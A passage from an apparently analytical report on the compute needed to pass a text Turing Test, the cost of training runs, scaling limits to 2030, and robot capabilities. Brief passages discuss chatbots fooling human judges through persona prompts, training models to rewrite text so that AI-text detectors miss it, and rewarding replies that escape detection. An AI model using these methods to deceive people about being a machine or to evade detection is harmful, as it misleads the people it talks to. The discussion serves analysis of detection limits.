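Measuring the slowdown factor would help more than any of these adjustments. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to stop as soon as they were 90 per cent sure of its source. Liu objected that comparing the volunteers with an ideal judge requires the true probability of a human sentence, which nobody can calculate. Liu suggested having people tell two language models apart instead, since the probabilities for both are known.

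Liu also made a rough estimate from the online game of two-minute chats. Each side wrote about 30 to 50 tokens and players were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time, from which Liu inferred a slowdown of only 5 to 14. With the original constants, people should then recognise Llama after 90 to 250 tokens. The median fifteen-minute conversation in Jones and Bergen's replication contained about eleven replies from each witness, which would total about 250 tokens if replies averaged 23 tokens each. Judges still took Llama for the human in 56 per cent of games. Either the slowdown is larger than Liu's estimate or the underlying model's loss poorly predicts how a prompted chatbot performs.

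A judge could also get help from a machine. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the leading language models can tell from one text whether a person or an AI wrote it. Letting judges consult such a model would greatly lower the slowdown factor, which would push the requirement back towards the top of the table. Theory also supports machine detection, within limits. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) cites a formal proof that detectors need longer samples as machine text approaches human quality, but notes that developers can train models to rewrite text so that detectors miss it.

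### Stretching the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Llama is about 25 times larger than the largest of these models and used 31 times as much text as the top of that range. With the corrected constants, a model that could keep the ideal judge from identifying it for 10,000 tokens would have 10¹⁹ parameters, more than 600 million times the largest in the fit, and 7 × 10¹⁹ training tokens. It is also unclear whether that much text could exist, and compute cannot simply replace it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that when the supply of text is fixed, adding parameters or repeating the text with standard methods eventually causes overfitting, which makes the model worse at predicting new text.

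There are signs that the formula becomes unreliable well before that scale. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves noticed that the relation between compute and loss curved slightly, so projections from small models differed from those from larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the size and data terms interact. In one comparison, this formula cut the error of extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds, but it barely improved the farthest extrapolations.

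A better theory might justify extrapolating so far, but *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) notes that there is little theoretical understanding of where scaling laws come from or what their exponents mean. The formula is a good summary of past training runs, and its estimate for Llama extends them only modestly, but its estimate for 10,000 tokens depends on the same curve continuing for another fourteen powers of ten in compute.

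### Matching people and fooling them

The direct approach also assumes that the model in the test writes as its pre-training loss implies. That loss is measured on web text, but the test uses conversation, and post-training rewards answers that people rate highly rather than answers typical of the web. A chatbot's polite, well-organised manner can therefore reveal it as a machine sooner than the formula predicts. A prompt can hide much of that manner, as the persona instructions did for GPT-4.5, so the same pre-training loss can lead to very different test results.

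GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona. An exact copy of a human witness would win half, so GPT-4.5 must have behaved measurably differently from real people. Judges who received feedback could learn to vote against whichever witness seemed more typically human. A strategy that works in a short test with amateurs might then fail in a stricter one, and a program would have to come closer to real human behaviour.

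A program still might not have to match human text in every respect. The loss counts all tokens equally, including prices, dates and fragments of web pages that no interrogator would ask about, and a program could predict these poorly without giving itself away. Barnett and Besiroglu accept the general point, which is why they call their result an upper bound. A system can excel at a task and still be easy to tell from a person, as with Go programs. Liu thought the extreme compute figures made it virtually certain that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up text predictor.

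Other features of a real test make it harder than the calculation assumes, so the upper bound may not hold for the text test. Liu's ideal judge only reads, but an interrogator can steer the conversation towards whatever the program does worst and collect more evidence per token than the average loss implies. Barnett and Besiroglu also treat language as a process whose statistics stay the same, although they acknowledge that real language is different. In a long conversation, a witness may contradict something it wrote two hours earlier, which adds almost nothing to the average loss but could decide the verdict.

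Harnad's lifelong pen-pal shows how poorly the calculation can match the actual problem. Fifty years of weekly letters come to about 1.7 million tokens. With the corrected constants and a slowdown of 53, the formula gives 3 × 10⁴² FLOP of pre-training. But a program could meet much of the need for memory and current news by storing its letters and looking things up, and neither changes the underlying model's loss.

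## What training costs in money

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing to train Llama-3.1-405B cost about $53 million. That excludes salaries and earlier experiments. At three other AI companies, experiments and other research took most of the research computing budget. Since 2024, the cost of the largest training runs has risen to several hundred million dollars each, while the cost of training a model as good as Llama-3.1-405B has fallen, probably to less than $15 million.

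### From FLOP to dollars

Cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour, so pricing a training run starts with converting its FLOP into chip-hours:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains during the run, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s for this kind of arithmetic. Meta's chips sustained about 400 trillion, a utilisation of 40 per cent. At that speed, Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP took 26.4 million chip-hours, which cost $53 million at $2 an hour. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $62 million.

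The hourly rate is the weakest part of the calculation. In the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar chips, which puts the Llama run between $40 million and $79 million. Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* estimated $170 million, or about $5.50 for each chip-hour Meta counted. Large customers usually negotiate prices much lower than those cloud companies advertise, so the lower figures are closer to what such a run would cost. Utilisation matters just as much, because a developer whose chips sustained 20 per cent of their peak speed would need twice as many chip-hours for the same training as one whose chips sustained 40 per cent.

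### Renting chips and owning them

Meta owns its chips, as Google does, and an owner's costs differ from a tenant's. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, priced 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Their cloud-rental method multiplies chip-hours by a rental price, as in the Llama calculation. Their amortised method assumes that the developer owns the hardware, and counts the value it loses during the run as the cost:

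amortised cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value as newer chips do the same arithmetic for less money. The rate applies to the chip's remaining value, which falls throughout the year, so a chip keeps 72 per cent of its price after one year rather than 68 per cent.

A company buying A100s, the predecessors of the H100, in 2020 would have paid $15,000 per chip. The rest of the server would have brought the cost per chip to $24,900, and the switches and cables connecting the servers to about $30,600. If a training run started a year later, each chip and its share of this equipment would be worth $22,200 and lose about 82 cents of value per hour. A million chip-hours would therefore cost about $820,000 before electricity.

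Cottier and colleagues calculate the electricity cost by multiplying the chip-hours by the hardware's maximum power, the average fraction of that maximum it draws (75 per cent for GPUs), an allowance for cooling and the price of electricity. For Llama, with 1.3 kilowatts of server power per chip, a 10 per cent allowance for cooling and a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this comes to about $2.3 million. Across the models in the study, energy averaged 9 per cent of the amortised cost, the chips 44 per cent, the rest of the servers 29 per cent and the network 17 per cent.

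By the amortised method, the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average. Those in Stanford's *AI Index* for 2024 were $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. The gap is wider for Gemini Ultra because Google trained it on TPUs, its own accelerators, which cost the company an estimated $5,000 each, while rental prices include the cloud provider's profit.

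Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method for the largest models, but it leaves out the data-centre building, its maintenance staff and interest on loans. They estimate that the true cost for models trained on GPUs could be 0.3 to 4 times their figure, so GPT-4's run could have cost from $12 million to $160 million. They could check their methods against only two models with independent cost figures. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, the company's attempt to replicate GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million from rental prices and $0.7 million from amortisation. For BLOOM, a model built by a publicly funded research project, they inferred a cost of $1.2 million, which lies between the estimates from the two methods.

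Neither method measures how much money a company needs before it can start training. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million up front, twenty times the amortised cost of the training run. Most of that is not a cost of GPT-4, because the owner can use the chips again.

The amortised cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Estimates for later models are roughly in line with that projection. Epoch AI put the cost of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about $490 million. Pricing its estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same way as Llama's gives about $700 million. If GPT-4's rental cost of $78 million had grown by a factor of 2.5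 a year, it would have reached about $650 million by July 2025.

### Staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They started from the contributors named on each paper, estimated how much time each spent on the project, and priced a year of full-time work at a median of $330,000, including company shares. Researchers, engineers and managers accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost of developing each model, or 19 to 33 per cent without the shares. The 49 per cent figure, for Gemini Ultra, is probably too high, because its paper lists 941 contributors and many may have done very little.

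The amortised cost of hardware for development, including experiments, rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. The staff share of costs hardly changed, so spending on staff must have risen about as fast as spending on hardware. Since hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of development costs for the four models, GPT-4 probably cost $140 million to $190 million to develop, around four times the cost of its final training run.

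### The research behind the final run

Developers' research computing includes experiments, abandoned models and using models to generate training text. Denain and Wu compared companies' yearly spending on research computing with the cost of the final training runs for the models the companies released. They took the spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents the companies published when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs from FLOP, using the formula above. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

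| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The percentages are rough. More than half of MiniMax's share could come from Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's figure for research computing covers only outside computing services, so Z.ai's true share could be lower. The split would also look different if the table measured FLOP instead of money. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so a dollar spent on them probably buys fewer operations.

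OpenAI's 9.6 per cent comes to about $480 million for the final training runs of all its releases, including GPT-4.5. At $2 per chip-hour, Epoch AI's estimates of the chip count and training time for GPT-4.5 give a cost of $170 million to $790 million for that model alone. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the $480 million estimate for all the runs.

Companies that trail the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can read the leaders' papers, train on the output of the leaders' models or just learn that something is possible. MiniMax, which spent the largest share on final runs, fits this pattern. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for training. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

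Cottier and colleagues had estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, with a median of 2.2, while the shares in the table imply 4 to 10 times. They counted only the work towards one model and relied on older projects such as OPT-175B, whose developers put the total at roughly twice the final run. Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers did in a year, including work for models that might appear much later or never. Multiplying the cost of Llama's run by 2.2 gives about $116 million, and dividing it by OpenAI's 9.6 per cent gives $550 million. The lower figure is a better guide to the cost of repeating Llama with a known method, and the higher one to the cost of running a laboratory that develops such methods.

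### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of this, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier. Free access to Claude took up to $640 million. The remaining $5.93 billion or more went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The Financial Times reported a similar division of capacity, with about 25 per cent for paying customers and the rest for research and training, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*.

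Anthropic does not publish how much of the $5.93 billion it spent on final training runs. If it divided the money as OpenAI did in 2024, the final runs cost about $570 million over those six months. However, the $5.93 billion also includes employees' everyday use of Claude, which is neither training nor research.

Anthropic's computing costs are growing faster than the cost of single training runs did. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts them at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023. Part of the latest increase reflects higher prices. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion that quarter on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

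Future commitments are far larger. The version of its prospectus that Anthropic filed on 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total is not a forecast of training costs, because the same chips will also serve customers and Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. It can leave one of these, for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But most of the obligations are firm. In an earlier draft that listed $518 billion, about 80 per cent could not be cancelled or was payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

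At the end of September, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what falls due in the following year. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing. Whether Anthropic can afford its commitments in later years depends on sales. The Financial Times' Unhedged newsletter calculated that it would need about $602 billion of revenue a year to earn a 20 per cent return on $1 trillion of commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $1 trillion AI bet*. That is about nine times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The calculation is deliberately crude, because it treats payments spread over some fifteen years as if Anthropic had already invested all the money.

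### DeepSeek-V3 and the falling cost of a fixed ability

While the largest runs have become more expensive, better methods have made it cheaper to reach any given level of ability. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, five months after Llama-3.1-405B. DeepSeek's technical report puts the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. It also reports that the model beat Llama-3.1-405B on most standard tests.

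DeepSeek-V3 cost less to train than Llama mainly because it needed less arithmetic. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6 × N × D gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. The H800s sustained about 340 trillion FLOP/s each, somewhat less than Meta's H100s, so faster chips don't explain the saving.

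DeepSeek's report states that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, the purchase of the 2,048 chips, and the training of DeepSeek's R1 series, the reasoning models whose output helped to train V3. If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at the companies in the table, the computing behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. It is therefore misleading to compare DeepSeek's $5.6 million with an American company's yearly spending. The figure is still about 90% less than the $53 million for Llama's final run, which has the same omissions.

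Estimates of the general rate of progress vary. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 language-model test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a given amount of compute achieves what would have taken 2.8 times as much a year earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in a January 2025 essay that the yearly gain had reached about four times, but he offered no dataset to support this.

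In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question whether one rate of efficiency gain can apply to models of every size. Earlier work implied that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models and combined the results with those in the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and this advantage grows with the amount of compute. Small models have therefore gained much less from a decade of research than the 22,000-fold figure suggests.

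### The price of passing the short test now

If the compute needed to match Llama halved every eight months, the final training run would cost about $5 million in November 2026, 28 months after Meta released the model, at $2 per chip-hour. The confidence interval gives a range of about $1 million to $13 million. DeepSeek-V3's cost falls within this range, although DeepSeek reached it only five months after Llama's release. The extrapolation assumes that the trend continued after 2023. It also assumes that models that predict text equally well are equally good at passing for a person, which is doubtful because a prompt changed the test scores so much.

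Smaller models may perform as well. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose imitations of social media discussions were hard to tell from real ones, would cost about $8 million to train at Meta's 2024 efficiency. But Jones and Bergen tested neither that model nor DeepSeek-V3 in their three-party games, so the cheapest model with a confirmed pass is still Llama-3.1-405B. Anyone can download its parameters for free, so someone who only wants a machine that can pass doesn't have to pay for training.

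Training such a model from scratch is still expensive for a university department, which would also have to pay experienced engineers and repeat some of the experiments. For a large AI company, the computing cost is trivial. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $5.6 million on computing in about 75 minutes.

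## How large training runs have become, and what limits them

The training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirteen times as much as Llama-3.1-405B. Electricity and chips are the tightest physical limits on larger runs, and the supply of usable text is the hardest limit to measure. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Data-centre construction and chip sales have kept up with that projection so far, but keeping that pace would take enormous spending.

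### The growth and its parts

Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in training compute has a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Its longer series, which starts in 2010 and includes vision, speech and game-playing systems, shows 4.4-fold annual growth. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much five years later.

None of the leading 2026 models has an official figure for its training compute. Some outsiders guess from the number of chips the companies probably had that the largest took a little over 10²⁷ FLOP. By March 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. If its chips ran as efficiently as Meta's, the site could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 42 days.

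A training run can grow by using more chips, faster chips or more time, and the three factors multiply. Epoch AI found that the largest runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. New chips have become roughly 1.44 times faster each year, the rate Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 projection. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, the number of chips must then have grown about 2.5-fold a year, since 1.4 × 1.44 × 2.5 ≈ 5. This split is rough. Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth since 2018, but 1.4 must be multiplied by itself nearly five times over to reach 5, which suggests a share closer to a fifth.

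According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months up to 2025, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Since August 2024, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Multiplying 3.3 by the 1.4-fold annual growth from longer runs gives 4.6-fold a year, which roughly matches the growth in training compute.

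### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

Each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5 did not. Another such increase would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains that OpenAI was short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably around half of the total, for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments.

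OpenAI could also train an existing model to reason through problems, which brought comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost of a larger pre-training run. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment, and You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Waiting another year for enough chips would have left OpenAI without a new flagship model while its competitors released theirs.

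Both reasons were temporary. Reasoning training becomes expensive as developers expand it, and Epoch AI's researchers doubted in 2025 that it could keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year. If the guesses about 2026 models are right, the first run of 10²⁷ FLOP came before 2027, the earliest You had expected it. A larger run doesn't guarantee a better model. Grok 4 had a larger training run than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 but was not markedly better than either.

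### The 2024 projection

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible. That is 5,000 times Llama's training compute, and it exceeds GPT-4's by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI estimated each limit separately:

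| Limit | Supply available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

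An H100 equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches the peak speed of one H100. Training compute would need to grow only about threefold a year from Grok 4 to reach a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. That would still be too little for some versions of a stricter text test. Under the direct approach, a model would need 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³² FLOP to get through 10,000 tokens with a judge 53 times slower than ideal.

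### Electricity

With its share of the server, network and cooling, an H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, so Llama's 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed for a given amount of computation by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times larger would need about 200 times as much power, or some 6 gigawatts.

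Few places can supply that much power. In 2024, the nearly 300 data centres of Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, had about 5 gigawatts combined. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but a transmission line takes about ten. The average wait to connect a new power plant to the grid had reached five years.

Construction has nevertheless been fast. New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is now the largest site by computing power. If the doubling continued, the record would pass 5 gigawatts in early 2028, but two years of data are a weak basis for that forecast. Spare power is already scarce. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* quoted the head of a cloud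 company as saying that customers had claimed all the power available through 2026.

A developer can also divide a run between sites, because training adjusts the parameters only once per batch of text. Each site processes part of the batch, and then the sites exchange their corrections to the parameters. Epoch AI calculated how signal delay would limit a run on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and each exchange requires two trips, which allows about 240 million exchanges in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

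The volume of data exchanged matters more than the distance it travels. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each exchange through a single high-end network switch would take about five seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can use many switches in parallel, and extra fibre costs little compared with the chips. Epoch AI therefore expected network capacity to allow at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

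In Epoch AI's central estimate, the best-supplied company could gather about 8 gigawatts across its sites for one training run. This assumed the company would devote 80 per cent of its capacity to training, which now looks too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between serving users and research, and experiments take much of the research half. But OpenAI's total capacity is growing quickly, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

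### Chips, packaging and memory

In 2024, the hardest part of chip production to expand was packaging, the step that joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging plants need complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, planned to expand its packaging by 60 per cent a year through 2026. Making the processors was easier, as two million H100s would have taken only about 5 per cent of TSMC's relevant production capacity. Memory was also in short supply, and its makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026.

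Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. The run would take about 290 days at the speed Meta's chips sustained, or half that if 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed. One company was unlikely to obtain more than about a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to reach about 100 million H100 equivalents.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Based on chip sales, Epoch AI found that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million before the end of 2027, more than two years earlier than in the projection. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent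 of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Demand has grown faster than supply, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

### Text and its substitutes

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text without duplicates, some thirty times as much as Llama's training data. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the training compute that D tokens can support is

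C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

so 500 trillion tokens would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Much of the web is too poor to use, however. The makers of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text, discarded about 85 per cent of their material. After a cut that severe, 75 trillion tokens would remain, enough for only 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a single pass. Developers can repeat good text, though Kim and colleagues found that the benefit eventually runs out.

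Images, video and sound might triple the supply of training data. That estimate counts a picture or a second of video as 22 tokens of text, but the plausible range is 2 to 290. It is also unclear how much pictures would improve a model's conversation.

Models can write training text, called synthetic data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in programming, where a developer can run the code and keep only what works. Epoch AI considered a model writing text for a successor with ten times its training compute. If the older model reasoned step by step, its text might be good enough to train the successor, but writing it would take ten times the usual compute. Producing the text would then take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total compute needed. Errors could also build up if each model learned mainly from its predecessor's text.

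Reinforcement learning relies even less on human text. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation can go into generating the attempts. For the Go program AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used roughly a hundred times as much computation to simulate games as to train the network.

Human conversation has no clear win condition, as Go does. Leading models can often recognise machine-written text, so a developer could reward replies that escape detection, but the detector must itself learn from human writing. Reinforcement learning therefore eases the data limit less for the text-based Turing Test than for mathematics or code.

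### How long a run should last

A longer run gets more work out of the same chips, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and technical progress multiplies the value of each dollar of computing by e^g a year. The effective compute of a run lasting T years is then proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve threefold a year and chips' performance per dollar 1.35-fold. That gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and a best length of 8.6 months.

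On the current trend, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Developers can train for longer, but the runs achieve less. By the same formula, a twelve-month run achieves only 6 per cent less than a run of the best length, and an eighteen-month run achieves 30 per cent less. Developers can also add newer chips partway through. But once runs stop getting longer, growth falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless the number or speed of the chips grows faster.

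### Delays between chips

A model's layers must run in order, because each needs the output of the one before. More chips can process more text at once but cannot remove the wait at each layer. Epoch AI estimated that one large multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, with 4.5 spent on the calculation and 9.2 on sharing the result among the eight chips in a server. Each layer needs eight such steps per batch, which take about 110 microseconds. Llama has 126 layers and its training took about a million batches, so these delays add up to less than four hours in a run of more than two months.

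The delays become serious in much larger runs, because larger models have more layers and need more batches. Bigger batches help only until extra text in each batch improves the model very little. Allowing for slower communication between servers, Epoch AI estimated that runs beyond 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP would require a different network design or some other change in method. Even the lower figure is fifteen times the compute of the run projected for 2030.

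### Capital

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, The Information reports. At that price, the 6 gigawatts for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $300 billion. The article describes capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing hardware. It introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out chips and depend heavily on outside finance.

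Hutcheson's argument for the opposite view is based on Anthropic, so money may be scarce for smaller cloud companies but plentiful for the leading laboratories. Even the largest companies are nearing the limit of what they can pay for out of income. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

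### Whether growth must slow before 2030

The leading laboratories have been able to expand faster than the world's chip supply because they began with a small share of it. Epoch AI's median estimates for five of them at the end of 2025 total about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, about 38% of the 16 million probably running worldwide. OpenAI had 1.7 million and Anthropic 1.2 million.

You argues that this room for expansion could disappear within a few years. If two companies with a fifth of the world's computing capacity quadrupled their own capacity every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling, total spending would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated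 economic growth. He does not predict a sudden halt, since even constant spending adds chips every year.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, argues more optimistically that current trends in computing, investment, data and energy can all continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a change in these trends. OpenAI also paused some training in August and September 2026 for safety reasons, not because of hardware limits.

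You's argument against another four years of fourfold growth is convincing, but the 2030 projection could still hold if growth is slower. GPT-4.5 probably used between a tenth and a quarter of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2024. If OpenAI gave a fifth of its capacity to one run, it would need 100 million H100 equivalents in total to assign 20 million to that run. It would reach that total at the end of 2028 if its capacity grew fourfold a year. At threefold growth it would get there in autumn 2029, just early enough to finish a nine-month run in 2030, and at twofold growth not until late 2031.

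Even threefold annual growth in AI computing is expensive. The world's AI computing tripled in 2025, while the largest cloud companies raised capital spending by about 70 per cent. If worldwide spending on AI rose by 70 per cent a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030.

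## What robots can do today, measured against people

Robots are much further from matching people in physical tasks than language models are from matching them in conversation. No robot can do all the housework that an ordinary adult can, and robots usually take 3 to 10 times as long as a person on the tasks they can do. In September 2026, humanoid robots from the American company Figure completed 56 per cent of the chores they attempted in unfamiliar homes. Robots do best where their surroundings are predictable, as in a warehouse, or where small errors do no harm, as in crossing a room, and worst when they have to handle varied objects in places that keep changing.

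### Epoch AI's ratings

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They chose tasks that had economic value, required useful underlying skills and had enough evidence to judge. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape and assessed its reliability, speed, cost and transfer (the ability to cope with objects and places not in its training). They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or are steered by a person, which rules out most industrial robots now in use.

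| Class | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Warehouse picking, underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Real use within a limited area or scope | Food delivery, carrying a person through a building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities work fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
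| Significant limits in lab | Single skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task have worked | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

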